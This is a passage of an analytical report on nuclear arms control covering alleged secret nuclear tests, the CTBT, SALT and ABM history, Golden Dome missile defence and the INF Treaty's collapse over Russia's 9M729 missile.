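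The United States is trying to get better at detecting such tests. On 30 September 2026, NNSA (2026) announced that it had set off chemical explosives that day in P Tunnel at the Nevada test site. Researchers recorded the blast with seismometers, infrasound and electromagnetic sensors, and took samples to track radioactive tracers. They will use the data to check their models of decoupled explosions. There was no nuclear reaction, so the experiment did not break the American moratorium. The agency ran similar experiments between 2021 and 2023, and Rodgers and Bermudez suggest that these may have helped American analysts reinterpret the data from 2020. Better models could make a future accusation more convincing, but analysts would still have few good recordings of an event that only one or two stations registered well.

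### From Russia's withdrawal to Trump's order

As these accusations accumulated, the Russian parliament voted in October 2023 to withdraw the country's ratification of the CTBT. Russian officials presented this as matching the United States, which had never ratified. The practical effect was small, because Russia has kept its domestic laws on carrying out the treaty and remains a signatory, with the weaker duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose. The withdrawal mattered mainly as a warning that Russia would test if the United States did.

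On 30 October 2025 Trump announced that he had ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. He did not say which countries or what kind of tests, and at first many analysts thought he might mean missile launches. His energy secretary said soon afterwards that no nuclear explosions were planned. That autumn the United States was the only country to vote against the annual UN resolution supporting the CTBT.

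President Putin replied that Russia would have to take reciprocal measures if the United States or another signatory tested. He told officials to submit proposals on first steps towards preparing a test. His spokesman said this meant they should consider whether to prepare, not begin preparing. China urged the United States to keep its moratorium. Neither Russia nor China announced a test.

DiNanno only partly explained "equal basis" in his February speech. He said Trump had been referring to Russian and Chinese tests that produced a nuclear yield, but did not say whether the United States would conduct such tests or how large they might be. Later that month Yeaw said he hoped the accusations would start a discussion of "responsible nuclear testing behavior going forward", a phrase that does not rule out some testing. Kimball reports an internal NNSA plan from February to carry out the president's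 directive before the end of 2028, but wrote in May that neither the White House nor the agency had clarified what kind of tests Trump meant.

No government had announced a nuclear test by mid-November 2026. In Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), a speech from 9 October, Kimball said no state was openly violating the treaty. Officials were still worried about a return to testing. Lederer quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, as warning in August that "even contemplating such a course is dangerous". Sputnik's *《全面禁止核試驗條約》組織：恢復核試驗可能引發“多米諾骨牌效應”* (2026), a Chinese-language report by the Russian state news agency, reports that Floyd spoke in November of a possible "domino effect" if any country tested.

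### Whether the norm is eroding from below

The norm against testing could weaken gradually if governments came to accept small explosions while still avoiding large ones, but the alleged Chinese test is poor evidence that this has happened. DiNanno said China concealed its tests "because it recognized these tests violate test ban commitments". If he is right, China expected trouble from being found out, so the norm still influenced its behavior even though it did not prevent the test.

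The American response to the alleged tests is a greater danger than the tests themselves. A secret test does not affect what other governments do until someone alleges it, and the allegation can have the same effect whether it is true or false. The United States has gone from accusing its rivals of secret tests to citing those tests as a reason to resume its own. If it announced that it had carried out even a very small supercritical test, that would be the first such test acknowledged by a major power since 1996. Russia would then have to decide whether a test in Nevada with a yield of a few tonnes justified the response it had threatened.

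Other governments would probably be less united than they were against India and Pakistan in 1998. Before the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the European Union wanted members to express regret that Russia had withdrawn its ratification of the test ban treaty. The Non-Aligned states, a large group of mostly developing countries, were unwilling to criticise Russia or China and aimed their own draft at the United States. If the evidence for a test is one faint seismic signal, each group can believe the government it already trusts.

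The military consequences would depend on the tests' size. According to the National Academy's 2012 study, experiments barely above the critical threshold are useful mainly for safety checks, computer codes and some simple fission designs. Between 100 tonnes and a kiloton, a state could improve its designs for compressing the plutonium and prove that a compact warhead works, but it could not fully develop a new hydrogen bomb. Tests with yields of a few kilograms or tonnes would therefore preserve most of the ban's military effect.

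Rodgers and Bermudez oppose a return to full-scale testing, but if the Trump administration insists on tests, they would prefer an agreement that allows very small ones, perhaps below 500 tonnes, with monitoring. One advantage is that the CTBTO's network can already identify explosions above that limit. The Pentagon asked for the same limit in 1995, and it would permit much of the range in which tests become useful for new designs. Testing in cavities would make the limit harder to enforce. In theory, a 10-kiloton explosion in a rock cavity could look like one of 250 to 500 tonnes, although the cavity would have to be more than 80 metres across. A zero-yield limit is harder to verify, but a government that announces even a tiny test has clearly broken it.

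Countries have continued to refrain from large nuclear explosions, and nothing in the record since 2019 suggests that a major power has secretly conducted one. Restraint on the smallest tests has always depended on trust, because no outside instrument could confirm that a country was refraining from them. That trust is much weaker than it was in 2019, and the American president has cited alleged tests by rival countries as a reason to resume American testing.

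### What visits to test sites could settle

In 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of the NNSA, suggested that the United States, Russia and China could monitor each other's subcritical experiments with radiation detectors. A self-sustaining reaction releases a burst of neutrons and gamma rays that a subcritical experiment does not, and a nearby instrument can measure the difference. Observers could therefore detect low-yield tests that seismometers miss. The hosts would have to let foreign specialists near some of their most secret work, so the three countries would need equipment that could confirm an experiment was subcritical without revealing its design.

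They would also have to agree on what the instruments should detect. *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons testing*, a paper from the Deep Cuts Commission, a group of arms control specialists, recommends expert talks on what each country thinks its moratorium covers, along with reciprocal openness at the test sites. Rodgers and Bermudez want the five powers to negotiate a common definition, and propose mutual visits to Lop Nur, Nevada and Novaya Zemlya, the Russian site. Such talks could show whether the American dispute with Russia is partly about interpretation. They would help less with China if, as DiNanno says, it knew it was breaking the rule.

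Observers at a declared experiment cannot detect one that the host conceals. Sensors close to the test sites would help detect concealed experiments. Liang cites a 2020 report by two experts at Lawrence Livermore, which found that the network might detect explosions of a few tonnes or less at a site if it had recordings of earlier explosions there for comparison. A right to inspect the scene of a suspicious signal would help more, and the CTBT provides for such inspections once it enters into force.

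Visits now would probably not resolve the dispute over June 2020. The radioactive xenon that inspectors usually look for has decayed. Caesium-137, another product of fission, takes 30 years to lose half its radioactivity, so drilling into the right cavity could still produce proof of a test. But the location is uncertain, and an unsuccessful search would not prove that China did not test.

Future visits could still weaken the argument for American tests. If observers established that Russia and China were conducting no supercritical experiments, testing on "an equal basis" would mean that the United States should conduct none either. That would remove Trump's stated reason for testing, though it would not stop a president who wanted an explosion as a show of strength. Campaigners first proposed such measures at the test sites in 2005, when some governments dismissed the idea as premature.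 Kimball was still asking the nuclear powers to adopt them in October 2026.

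## Earlier ceilings and the link to missile defence, 1922 to 2002

Governments limited each other's arsenals long before the first nuclear test. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped battleship tonnage at 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. The limits were below what most of the five already had, so they scrapped large numbers of battleships, according to a naval history from the U.S. Department of Defense.

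### Battleship ratios and the race in cruisers

The treaty capped battleships, battlecruisers and aircraft carriers. It limited cruisers, destroyers and submarines to 10,000 tons each but did not limit their number, as Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty* explains. The navies put their money into the ships they could still build in any number, and all five were soon launching cruisers of about 10,000 tons. A 1927 conference in Geneva tried to close this gap but failed, mainly because Britain wanted many small cruisers to protect its trade and the United States wanted fewer, larger ones.

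The London Naval Treaty of 1930 set tonnage limits for the smaller ships of the American, British and Japanese navies. It also divided cruisers into heavy and light types (EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty*) and halted the building of most replacement battleships until the end of 1936. Designers then built ships to the limits of the new categories. The United States and Japan each produced "light" cruisers with fifteen guns that were about as big as heavy ones, and Japan later refitted its ships with heavier guns. Because the treaty exempted most surface warships of 600 tons or less, Japan squeezed much of a destroyer's armament into hulls of about that size. One of these ships, the *Tomozuru*, capsized in a storm in March 1934.

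Japan objected more to the ratio than to the categories. According to Naval Gazing (2019), a naval history blog, Japanese planners had calculated that they needed 70 per cent of an enemy's strength to win in home waters, and the Washington treaty gave them 60. Japan had accepted the lower figure partly because the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications at most of their bases in the western Pacific. By 1934 it had conquered Manchuria and wanted equality. On 29 December that year, two days before the deadline for leaving at the first opportunity, it gave notice, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

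The Washington limits were in force for 13 years, a little less than START I or New START. The unequal ratio gave Japan, the weaker party, a permanent grievance, and Japan acted on it once it felt strong enough. But Japan's government was set on expansion and would probably have broken with the other naval powers whatever kind of rule it had signed.

### SALT I, SALT II and the growth in warheads

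The SALT I agreement of 1972 also had unequal numbers. It froze missile silos and submarine launch tubes at a combined 1,710 for the United States and 2,358 for the Soviet Union. The higher totals of 1,764 and 2,568 include extra submarine tubes that each side could add only by removing older launchers. The United States accepted the lower limit because it was ahead in bombers and warheads, which the agreement did not count. The United States had begun fitting missiles with several warheads that could each hit a separate target. An American Minuteman III with three warheads counted as one silo under the limit, as did a later Soviet missile, the SS-18, with as many as ten. Competition moved from launchers to warheads, much as it had moved from battleships to cruisers.

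Congress disliked the unequal totals and asked for equal ones next time. SALT II, which the two governments signed in June 1979, set several nested limits. Most of the force figures below come from *Statement on Soviet and United States Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Reagan, 1986). Those in the top row come from the data the two sides exchanged with the treaty.

| What counted | Limit for each side | US, 1979 | Soviet Union, 1979 |
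|---|---|---|---|
| All strategic launchers and heavy bombers | 2,400, then 2,250 | 2,283 | 2,504 |
| Multiple-warhead missiles on land and at sea | 1,200 | About 1,050 | About 750 |
| Multiple-warhead missiles on land | 820 | 550 | About 600 |

A further combined limit of 1,320 covered multiple-warhead missiles and bombers armed with cruise missiles. Reagan complained that the treaty "codified major arms buildups", and the two lower rows support that complaint. By his figures, Soviet missile warheads rose from about 7,000 to more than 9,000 between 1979 and 1986. He also said the treaty did not limit warheads, which was only partly true because it capped the number on each missile.

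### A ceiling kept without a treaty

After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, President Carter asked the Senate to put SALT II aside. Neither country ratified it, but both pledged to keep its terms. Reagan had called the treaty "fatally flawed" during his 1980 campaign, yet he continued the policy of observing its terms. When the treaty reached its end date of 31 December 1985, his spokesman said "the policy stays in place" (Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Honor Terms of SALT II Pact After It Expires*).

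Ceilings can last longer than event bans. The United States kept to the SALT II limits for more than seven years, while the testing moratorium of 1958 lasted less than three. The limits had no legal force, but they survived the Afghan war, the collapse of other arms talks in 1983 and a president who despised them. As engineers fitted more B-52 bombers with cruise missiles, the US navy dismantled old but working Poseidon submarines to stay under the SALT II ceiling of 1,320. The Soviet Union removed launch tubes from older submarines as it built new ones, to stay within SALT I.

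SALT II required little, however. The Soviet Union had the hardest obligation. It would have had to dismantle about 250 launchers or bombers to get down to 2,250, but it did not do so because the treaty never took effect. The United States mostly gave up submarines that were near the end of their lives. In May 1986 Reagan retired two more, and said he would have kept them if refuelling them had been worth the money.

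In the same statement Reagan announced that SALT II would no longer guide American decisions. He accused the Soviet Union of deploying a forbidden new missile, the SS-25, encrypting signals from its missile tests, and building an illegal radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. On 28 November 1986 the air force deployed its 131st B-52 with cruise missiles without removing anything in exchange, breaking the 1,320 limit (Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Breaks SALT II Limit, Deploys 131st Nuclear B-52*). Congress had passed a non-binding resolution in October urging him not to break it. An official quoted in Los Angeles Times' *Reagan Decides to Break SALT II Limit on Friday* guessed that he was also motivated by the deadlock after the Reykjavik summit and a wish "not to appear weak" during the scandal over secret arms sales to Iran.

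The alleged violations were serious, but Reagan had known about most of them for at least a year while he kept the limits. By late 1986 the treaty's end date had passed, and the United States stopped observing the ceiling once each new bomber would have meant giving up a weapon it might have wanted to keep. Even then, it did not start an arms race. In a July 1986 meeting, American officials had told the Soviets that the United States would not deploy more strategic delivery vehicles or missile warheads than they did, if the threat stayed much the same (Office of the Historian's *National Security Decision Directive 260*). This informal limit, which replaced the old one, was much looser.

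### Why missile defence unsettles a limit on missiles

Reykjavik had failed over missile defence, which has complicated limits on offensive weapons since the 1960s. A nuclear state deters an attack by being able to retaliate after it, so it cares less about how many warheads it owns than about how many would survive a first strike and reach their targets. If the enemy builds a defence, some of the surviving warheads will not get through.

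Missile defence weakens retaliation much more than it weakens a first strike. Suppose a state has 1,000 warheads and the enemy's interceptors can stop 100. If the state strikes first with all of them, it loses a tenth of its attack. If the enemy strikes first and destroys 800, the same interceptors stop half of the remaining 200. A defence that could never stop a full attack may therefore still look useful to a country that plans to strike first, or at least its rival has to consider that possibility.

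The rival can restore its position by keeping more warheads. Let *R* be the number of warheads that must arrive to deter an attack, *K* the number the defence can stop, and *s* the share of the force that survives a first strike. The state then needs a force of

N = (R + K) / s

Take *R* as 200. These are invented numbers, and real planners would also allow for missiles that fail.

| Warheads the defence can stop | Survivors needed | Force needed if 20% survive | Force needed if 50% survive |
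|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 1,000 | 400 |
| 50 | 250 | 1,250 | 500 |
| 100 | 300 | 1,500 | 600 |
| 200 | 400 | 2,000 | 800 |

When only a fifth of the force survives, the state needs five extra warheads for every one the defence can stop. Under New START's ceiling of 1,550, it could tolerate a defence that stopped 110 warheads. If the defence could stop more, the state would have to break the limit, make its weapons harder to destroy on the ground, or build weapons that can evade the interceptors. If it added warheads, the other side would face a larger threat and might add some too.

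Uncertainty makes this worse, because nobody knows how well a defence will work in a war, and a new missile takes ten years or more to build. A cautious planner who thinks the defence may stop anything from 20 to 200 warheads will prepare for 200. Lamb and Grego (2026), in *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous*, argue that rivals respond to what a defence might become, so even a defence that does not work can lead them to add warheads.

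### The ABM Treaty and its end

The ABM Treaty was meant to prevent this. When the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, put the argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in 1967, Kosygin was indignant, because he thought defence was moral and attack was not. By 1972 the Soviet government had accepted the argument, and the two countries signed the ABM Treaty on the same day as SALT I. The treaty banned any defence of a whole country and allowed each side two sites with 100 interceptors each. They cut this to one site each in 1974.

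One site could protect the capital and the other a field of missile silos. Defending silos protects weapons but leaves cities exposed, so it does not weaken the enemy's retaliation. In the example above, it raises the defender's *s*. If 30 per cent of the force survived instead of 20, a state facing no enemy defence would need about 670 warheads instead of 1,000. The United States built its one site beside missile silos in North Dakota and shut it down in 1976. The Soviet Union chose Moscow, which Russia still defends.

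The treaty also required new early-warning radars to stand at the edge of a country and face outwards, because one further inland could help to guide interceptors. The Krasnoyarsk radar was far from the border it faced, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted that it violated the treaty. The treaty survived this and Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme for a defence partly based in space. It lasted almost thirty years, far longer than SALT I. Like SALT II, it was easy to keep for much of that time, because neither country knew how to build a defence that would stop a large attack.

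By the late 1990s the United States wanted a small national missile defence against countries such as North Korea, but the ABM Treaty did not allow one. On 13 December 2001 President George W. Bush gave six months' notice of withdrawal. He said that the treaty "hinders our government's ability" to protect Americans from terrorists and "rogue-state" missiles (quoted in Arms Control Association, *Brief Chronology of START II*). The withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002 with little protest (Boese 2002, *U.S. Withdraws From ABM Treaty; Global Response Muted*).

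Russia announced the next day that it was no longer bound by START II, the 1993 treaty that would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads. The Russian parliament had approved the treaty in 2000, but on condition that the United States also ratify a set of 1997 agreements, some of which updated the ABM Treaty. The Senate never voted on them. START II was therefore already very unlikely to take effect, and Boese (2002), in *Russia Declares Itself No Longer Bound by START II*, called the announcement "more symbolic than substantive".

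### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a much larger defence, now called Golden Dome, against missiles from any country, including Russia and China. It is supposed to include interceptors in orbit that would hit missiles soon after launch. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in May 2026 that a system able to do all this would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years.

The Pentagon's plan is narrower. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, described two stages in September. The first, due by 2028, would connect existing systems to stop an attack by a smaller power or a surprise strike on the country's leaders. The second, due by 2035, would rely on newer technology such as directed-energy weapons. Twelve companies have passed ground tests for the space-based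 interceptors, and flight tests are due in 2027. Guetlein has put the programme's cost at $185 billion over ten years. Congress has provided $5.6 billion for the interceptors, but now looks unlikely to provide the $18 billion that Trump requested for Golden Dome projects in the 2027 budget.

Russia and China have criticised the plan with an argument close to the one above. In a joint statement in May 2025, published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, they accused Washington of rejecting the "inseparable interrelationship" between offensive and defensive arms. They described a first strike followed by interception of a "radically weakened retaliatory strike". Their 2019 statement was much briefer and vaguer, according to Liang (2025) in *China, Russia Sharpen 'Golden Dome' Missile Defense Critique*. The two countries repeated the criticism at a summit in May 2026, where China also endorsed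 a freeze at New START's limits, according to OSW (2026), a research centre in Warsaw. In August, Gennady Gatilov, Russia's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, said that Golden Dome also includes offensive capabilities, according to the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti (2026).

The Pentagon's narrower first stage will probably not reassure them, because a defence against a small attack also defends against the few missiles that might survive a first strike. Trump, Xi Jinping and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and reaffirmed that a nuclear war should never be fought (Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026), in *China and Russia release 'peace declaration' after Trump, Xi, Putin meeting*). They also promised talks on reducing nuclear risks, but published accounts of their declaration mention no limit on missile defence.

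### Whether the defences were too weak to matter

Sceptics of this argument say that American defences have never been good enough to threaten Russia's deterrent, and that Moscow used them as an excuse. The events of 2002 give this view considerable support. A Russian official told reporters that the American system "exists in virtual space, not in reality" and that Russia did not need to retaliate (Bellona). In 1991 the Soviet Union had declared that an American exit from the ABM Treaty could justify leaving START I, but Russia stayed in START I until it expired in 2009. Three weeks before the American withdrawal, Putin had signed the Moscow Treaty, which set a lower warhead limit than START II.

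Russia also had its own reasons for leaving START II. Land-based missiles with multiple warheads were the core of its force, and it would have had to build hundreds of single-warhead missiles to reach the permitted total without them. Bellona (2002), a Norwegian environmental group, reported that the ultranationalist politician Vladimir Zhirinovsky called the day a "holiday" because Russia could now "do whatever we want".

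US missile defences are also small compared with Russia's arsenal. By the end of 2017 the United States had 44 interceptors in Alaska and California that could reach long-range missiles. If commanders fired four at each incoming warhead and always succeeded, they would stop 11. In the example above, Russia would need 55 more warheads to compensate, which is few compared with the 1,550 it could deploy, and it could use decoys instead. Even Golden Dome has not yet led Russia to abandon numerical limits. In September 2025, eight months after Trump ordered the system, Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for another year.

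But Russia did respond with new kinds of weapon. In 2018 Putin presented several delivery systems designed to get past missile defences, and described them as an answer to the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. Some may have had as much to do with prestige, but Russia spent years and a great deal of money developing them, which suggests that its concern about defences was more than a pretext. The defences seem to have affected the kinds of weapon Russia built more than the number it deployed.

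The sceptics' argument is much weaker for China. In 2002 China had about 20 missiles that could reach the whole of the United States. If a fifth of them survived a first strike, four would be left, and even a defence that stopped only 11 warheads could stop them all. China has since expanded its arsenal greatly. It has not said how much of this is a response to missile defence, and it has other motives, including its rivalry with the United States over Taiwan. No treaty capped Chinese forces, so the expansion did not directly break any ceiling. But when New START expired, the Trump administration cited China's growing stockpile as a reason to seek a different kind of treaty (Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). If missile defence did encourage China's build-up, it has indirectly damaged US-Russian limits.

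## The INF Treaty: a ban on a class of missiles and its end in 2019

Four months after the Reykjavik summit failed over missile defence, the Soviet Union offered to deal with medium-range missiles separately, and in December 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty. The missiles had troubled Europe since the late 1970s, when the Soviet Union began to deploy the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could hit most NATO countries but not the United States. Some European leaders doubted that an American president would risk an attack on American cities to defend Western Europe. In 1979 NATO decided to station 572 new American missiles in Western Europe while offering negotiations. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, nearly three million Europeans protested in October 1983, shortly before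 the first missiles arrived.

### What the treaty banned

The *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, published in full by the U.S. Department of State, barred both sides from possessing, producing or flight-testing ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whether they carried nuclear or conventional warheads. Each side had 18 months to destroy missiles with ranges up to 1,000 kilometres and three years to destroy the rest, along with the launchers. Missiles on ships, submarines and aircraft stayed legal. Both sides could also keep the warheads and guidance systems from the destroyed missiles and use them in other weapons.

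Under the INF Treaty, if one missile of a type had a forbidden range, every missile of that type was illegal, so a state could not keep some by claiming it had shortened their range.

By May 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Most of the difference was in shorter-range missiles, of which the Soviet Union had declared 926 and the United States 170. The Soviet Union's 654 SS-20s carried three warheads each, while every American missile carried one. Despite the unequal cuts, both countries ended at zero, so neither had to accept a permanently lower limit than the other, as Japan had to after 1922.

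### Inspectors at the factory gates

Earlier treaties had relied almost entirely on satellites and other national technical means. The INF Treaty let each side inspect the other's declared missile bases and support sites at short notice. Each side was allowed 20 of these visits a year at first and 10 a year by the end, for a total of 185 over 13 years. Inspectors could not visit undeclared sites.

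Each side also kept inspectors permanently at one of the other's factories. Thirty Americans lived beside the missile plant at Votkinsk, near the Ural Mountains, according to *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026). The plant still assembled a long-range missile with a stage that looked like part of an SS-20, so the Americans had to check that no SS-20s left with the legal missiles. Thirty Soviet inspectors moved to Utah in June 1988 to watch the Hercules plant, which had made rocket motors for the American Pershing missiles. They checked every departing vehicle that was long enough to hold a banned missile, according to The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*.

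The inspections ended in May 2001, as the treaty provided, but the ban had no end date. American intelligence agencies believe that Russia began developing a forbidden missile only a few years later. The inspections might well have missed it even if they had continued. The inspectors at Votkinsk were watching for ballistic missiles, which fly most of the way unpowered, and the new weapon was a cruise missile, which has wings and flies under engine power. A different organisation, the Novator design bureau, developed it.

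### How the United States inferred the range of the 9M729

The treaty defined a new ballistic missile's range as the farthest it had flown in a test, but a cruise missile's range as the distance it could fly before its fuel ran out, whether or not anyone had flown it that far. Cruise missiles can turn and change altitude, and engineers can end a test early, so a single flight gives only a minimum for a cruise missile's range. To estimate the maximum, analysts also need to know how much fuel the missile carries and how much it weighs.

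An exception for testing made this harder, because a state could fire a cruise missile intended for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land, to any distance. In November 2018 the American director of national intelligence, Dan Coats, accused Russia of using this exception as cover. According to his office's statement, *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia’s INF Treaty Violation*, Russia first tested the 9M729 missile from a fixed launcher to well over 500 kilometres, then from a mobile launcher to less than 500 kilometres. The long flights would have been legal for a naval missile, and the short ones for a short-range army missile, but if the same missile made both, it was a ground-launched missile with a forbidden range.

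The accusation therefore depended on showing that the missiles in the two sets of tests were the same, which took years. American officials knew of cruise missile tests in 2008 but at first could not tell that the missile was meant for use on land. They raised the matter with Russia in 2013 and accused it publicly in July 2014. The Federation of American Scientists' *Russia Declared In Violation Of INF Treaty* suggested at the time that intelligence analysts had long disagreed, or that the missile had not flown more than 500 kilometres until a later test. Russia reportedly deployed the missile in December 2016.

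### What each side showed in public

The United States gave Russia the coordinates of the tests, the names of the companies involved and the designation of the launcher vehicle, but did not publish any flight records. Russia at first denied that any such missile existed. After the United States named the 9M729 in November 2017, Russia acknowledged the missile but said it could not fly as far as 500 kilometres.

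On 23 January 2019 Russia showed a launcher and a missile container to journalists and foreign military attachés. The United States and most of its allies stayed away. Russian officers said the 9M729 had the same engine and fuel system as an older missile, the 9M728, but was 53 centimetres longer because of a larger warhead and a new guidance system. They gave its range as 480 kilometres, compared with 490 for the 9M728. The War Zone's *Russia Shows Off Parts of Its Controversial Cruise Missile System* noted that Russia had not shown the missile itself, and said it was unclear why Russia would develop a longer missile that needed a bigger launcher and had a shorter range.

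The head of Russia's missile and artillery forces also said that all tests of surface-to-surface missiles at the site between 2008 and 2014, apart from intercontinental ones, had stayed under the treaty's limit. Podvig (2019), in *Moscow shows the 9M729 missile*, thought this claim was specific enough for the United States to refute if it had the evidence, and urged American officials to say exactly where it was wrong. He added that the statement might not cover naval missiles, which would leave the alleged flights from a fixed launcher unexplained.

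The American account is probably right, although outsiders cannot check it. The Obama administration, which wanted to save the treaty, reached the same conclusion as the Trump administration. All the NATO allies endorsed the finding in December 2018, though two months earlier they had called it the "most plausible assessment". Russia first denied the missile and later defended it, which also counts against Moscow but does not establish how far the missile could fly.

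### Russia's counter-charges

Russia, in turn, accused the United States of three violations. One concerned target missiles, some of which flew about 1,000 kilometres, that the United States fires to test its defences. This complaint was weak because the treaty applied only to missiles that delivered weapons, and the target missiles had never carried warheads. Russia also argued that armed drones were cruise missiles, which the treaty defined as unmanned, self-propelled vehicles that fly by aerodynamic lift. Armed drones come close to fitting that definition. The United States replied that a drone releases its weapons and returns to base, and that the treaty did not restrict reusable aircraft.

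The third complaint was more serious. The United States had installed missile-defence interceptors in Romania in a land-based version of the Mk-41, a launcher that also fires Tomahawk cruise missiles from American warships. American officials said the Romanian version lacked the software and equipment to fire Tomahawks. It had also never launched a ground-based cruise missile, so it was probably legal under the treaty's definitions. But Russia could not confirm the difference between the two versions from outside, and the treaty did not require that difference to be visible. The US Army later built a mobile launcher, the Typhon, that uses a variant of the Mk-41 to fire Tomahawks from land. Russia's worry is easier to understand in light of the Typhon, though the Typhon does not show that the launchers in Romania could fire Tomahawks.

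### Why no procedure settled the dispute

The treaty's forum for disputes, the Special Verification Commission, had to meet if either side asked. It met over these accusations in November 2016 and December 2017. The commission had no judge and could not vote or order an inspection, so it could resolve a dispute only if both governments agreed. Russia denied that the missile had broken the limit, and neither meeting made progress.

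In Geneva in January 2019, Russia reportedly offered to display the 9M729 missile and demonstrate that it could not reach the forbidden range, if the United States would show that the launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. The United States refused and demanded that Russia destroy every 9M729 and its launchers. The US negotiator, Andrea Thompson, said an inspection would not reveal how far the missile could fly. She was right that displaying the missile's container could not establish its range. Experts from both countries could have measured the fuel tank and reviewed the flight records together, but Russia would have had to discuss tests it refused to acknowledge, and the United States might have had to reveal how it had monitored them.

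The Krasnoyarsk radar dispute had also lasted years. The United States found the radar in 1983, and the Soviet Union began dismantling it in 1990. But a large building in Siberia was much easier to identify than a missile's range was to determine. Gorbachev also wanted better relations with Washington by then, while Putin's government had no comparable reason to concede.

### China's missiles

On 20 October 2018 Trump announced that the United States would leave the treaty, citing the Russian violation and China, which had never joined. According to Topychkanov and Davis in *Russian–United States nuclear arms control and disarmament*, most of China's missiles had ranges that the treaty forbade to the United States and Russia. China showed no interest in joining, which would have required it to destroy most of its missile force, while the United States and Russia had already given up their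 missiles of those ranges.

Supporters of withdrawal argued that the United States needed land-based missiles because its air bases in Asia were vulnerable to attack and its navy was overstretched. Opponents replied that ships and aircraft could cover the same targets in China without breaking the treaty. They also doubted that Asian allies would accept the missiles.

The official record suggests that Russia's violation was the main cause of the treaty's end. The Trump administration reviewed the treaty in 2017 and decided to keep it. It began research on a new American missile but promised to stop if Russia complied. Even after Trump announced that he would withdraw, the United States gave Russia 60 days to destroy the 9M729 and then another six months before the withdrawal took effect.

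But the violation does not explain the timing very well. By October 2018 the accusation had been public for four years, and the missile had reportedly been deployed for almost two. Defense Secretary James Mattis had said in early 2017 that the missile would not give Russia a "significant military advantage". The national security adviser, John Bolton, had earlier called the breach an opportunity to leave a treaty that did not bind China, North Korea or Iran. The 60-day delay came only after European allies had asked for it.

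Russia's violation made it much easier for the United States to withdraw with its allies' support, and it probably determined when and how the treaty ended. China's missiles gave the United States more reason to withdraw and made the Trump administration less willing to compromise to save the treaty. If Russia had promised to destroy the 9M729, the treaty might have lasted some years longer, but the United States would still have wanted missiles for Asia.

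Other countries' missiles may also have contributed to the Russian violation. In 2007 Russia's defence minister told his American counterpart, Robert Gates, that Russia wanted to leave the treaty so it could deploy missiles against Iran, Pakistan and China. That year Russia, with American support, proposed opening the treaty to every state with such missiles, but none joined. But Coats believed the 9M729 was aimed mainly at Europe, and Russia had long complained about NATO's enlargement and missile defences. Russia could have withdrawn legally, but staying in the treaty kept the United States bound while Russia developed the missile.

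### Deployments after August 2019

The United States left the treaty on 2 August 2019. Russia promised not to deploy missiles of the forbidden ranges in any region until American ones arrived there. NATO rejected the offer because it believed the 9M729 was already in place. In October 2020 Putin also proposed mutual inspections. NATO could check that there were no 9M729s in Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, and Russia could visit the interceptor sites in Romania and Poland. In January 2022 the United States said it was willing to discuss limits and transparency, but it broke off the talks when Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine the next month.

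On 4 August 2025, Russia ended its moratorium on intermediate-range missiles. Its foreign ministry said the conditions for the moratorium had disappeared because American missiles were effectively being deployed in Europe and Asia (TASS). The table uses information from Liang (2025), *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*.

| Weapon | Country | Tests, use and deployment |
|---|---|---|
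| 9M729 cruise missile | Russia | Four battalions reported in 2019, possibly a fifth since |
| Oreshnik ballistic missile | Russia | First used against Ukraine in November 2024; in serial production by August 2025; deployment in Belarus planned for 2026 |
| Typhon launcher for Tomahawks | United States | Sent to the Philippines in 2024 and Australia in 2025 for exercises |
| Long-range Hypersonic Weapon | United States | First sent abroad in July 2025, to Australia |
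| Precision Strike Missile | United States | Flew beyond its original limit of 499 kilometres in October 2021 |

Russia has since used the 9M729 against Ukraine, according to EurAsian Times' *Decoding 9M729, The Missile That Killed INF Treaty*. Loss and Westgaard (2026) say in *The Bear With The Bomb* that Russia moved some nuclear warheads to Belarus in May 2026.

In 1987 West Germany promised to scrap its 72 Pershing missiles if the superpowers scrapped theirs. By July 2026 Germany was planning to strengthen its deterrence with American intermediate-range weapons, a plan that NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, called excellent news (Tageblatt's *US-Raketen für Deutschland* (2026)). Germany also plans to spend €12 billion on cruise and hypersonic missiles of its own, according to Militarnyi's *Germany Invests €12 Billion in Its Own Cruise and Hypersonic Missiles* (2026). French officials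 worry that such weapons could escalate a war with Russia (hartpunkt's *Europäische Deep-Strike-Fähigkeiten und die Frage der nuklearen Eskalation* (2026)). YAC News' *NATO plans deep strikes on Russian bases and factories if attacked* (2026) reports that most of Europe's new missiles are due from 2027.

Russian officials object to the weapons in Asia too. RUSI's *New START Expiry* (2026) cites a Russian admiral who considers American missiles in East Asia a threat to Russia's long-range nuclear forces. It also says Moscow is concerned about Japan's purchase of 400 Tomahawks. Japan is buying them mainly because of China.

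### Whether restraint outlasted the treaty

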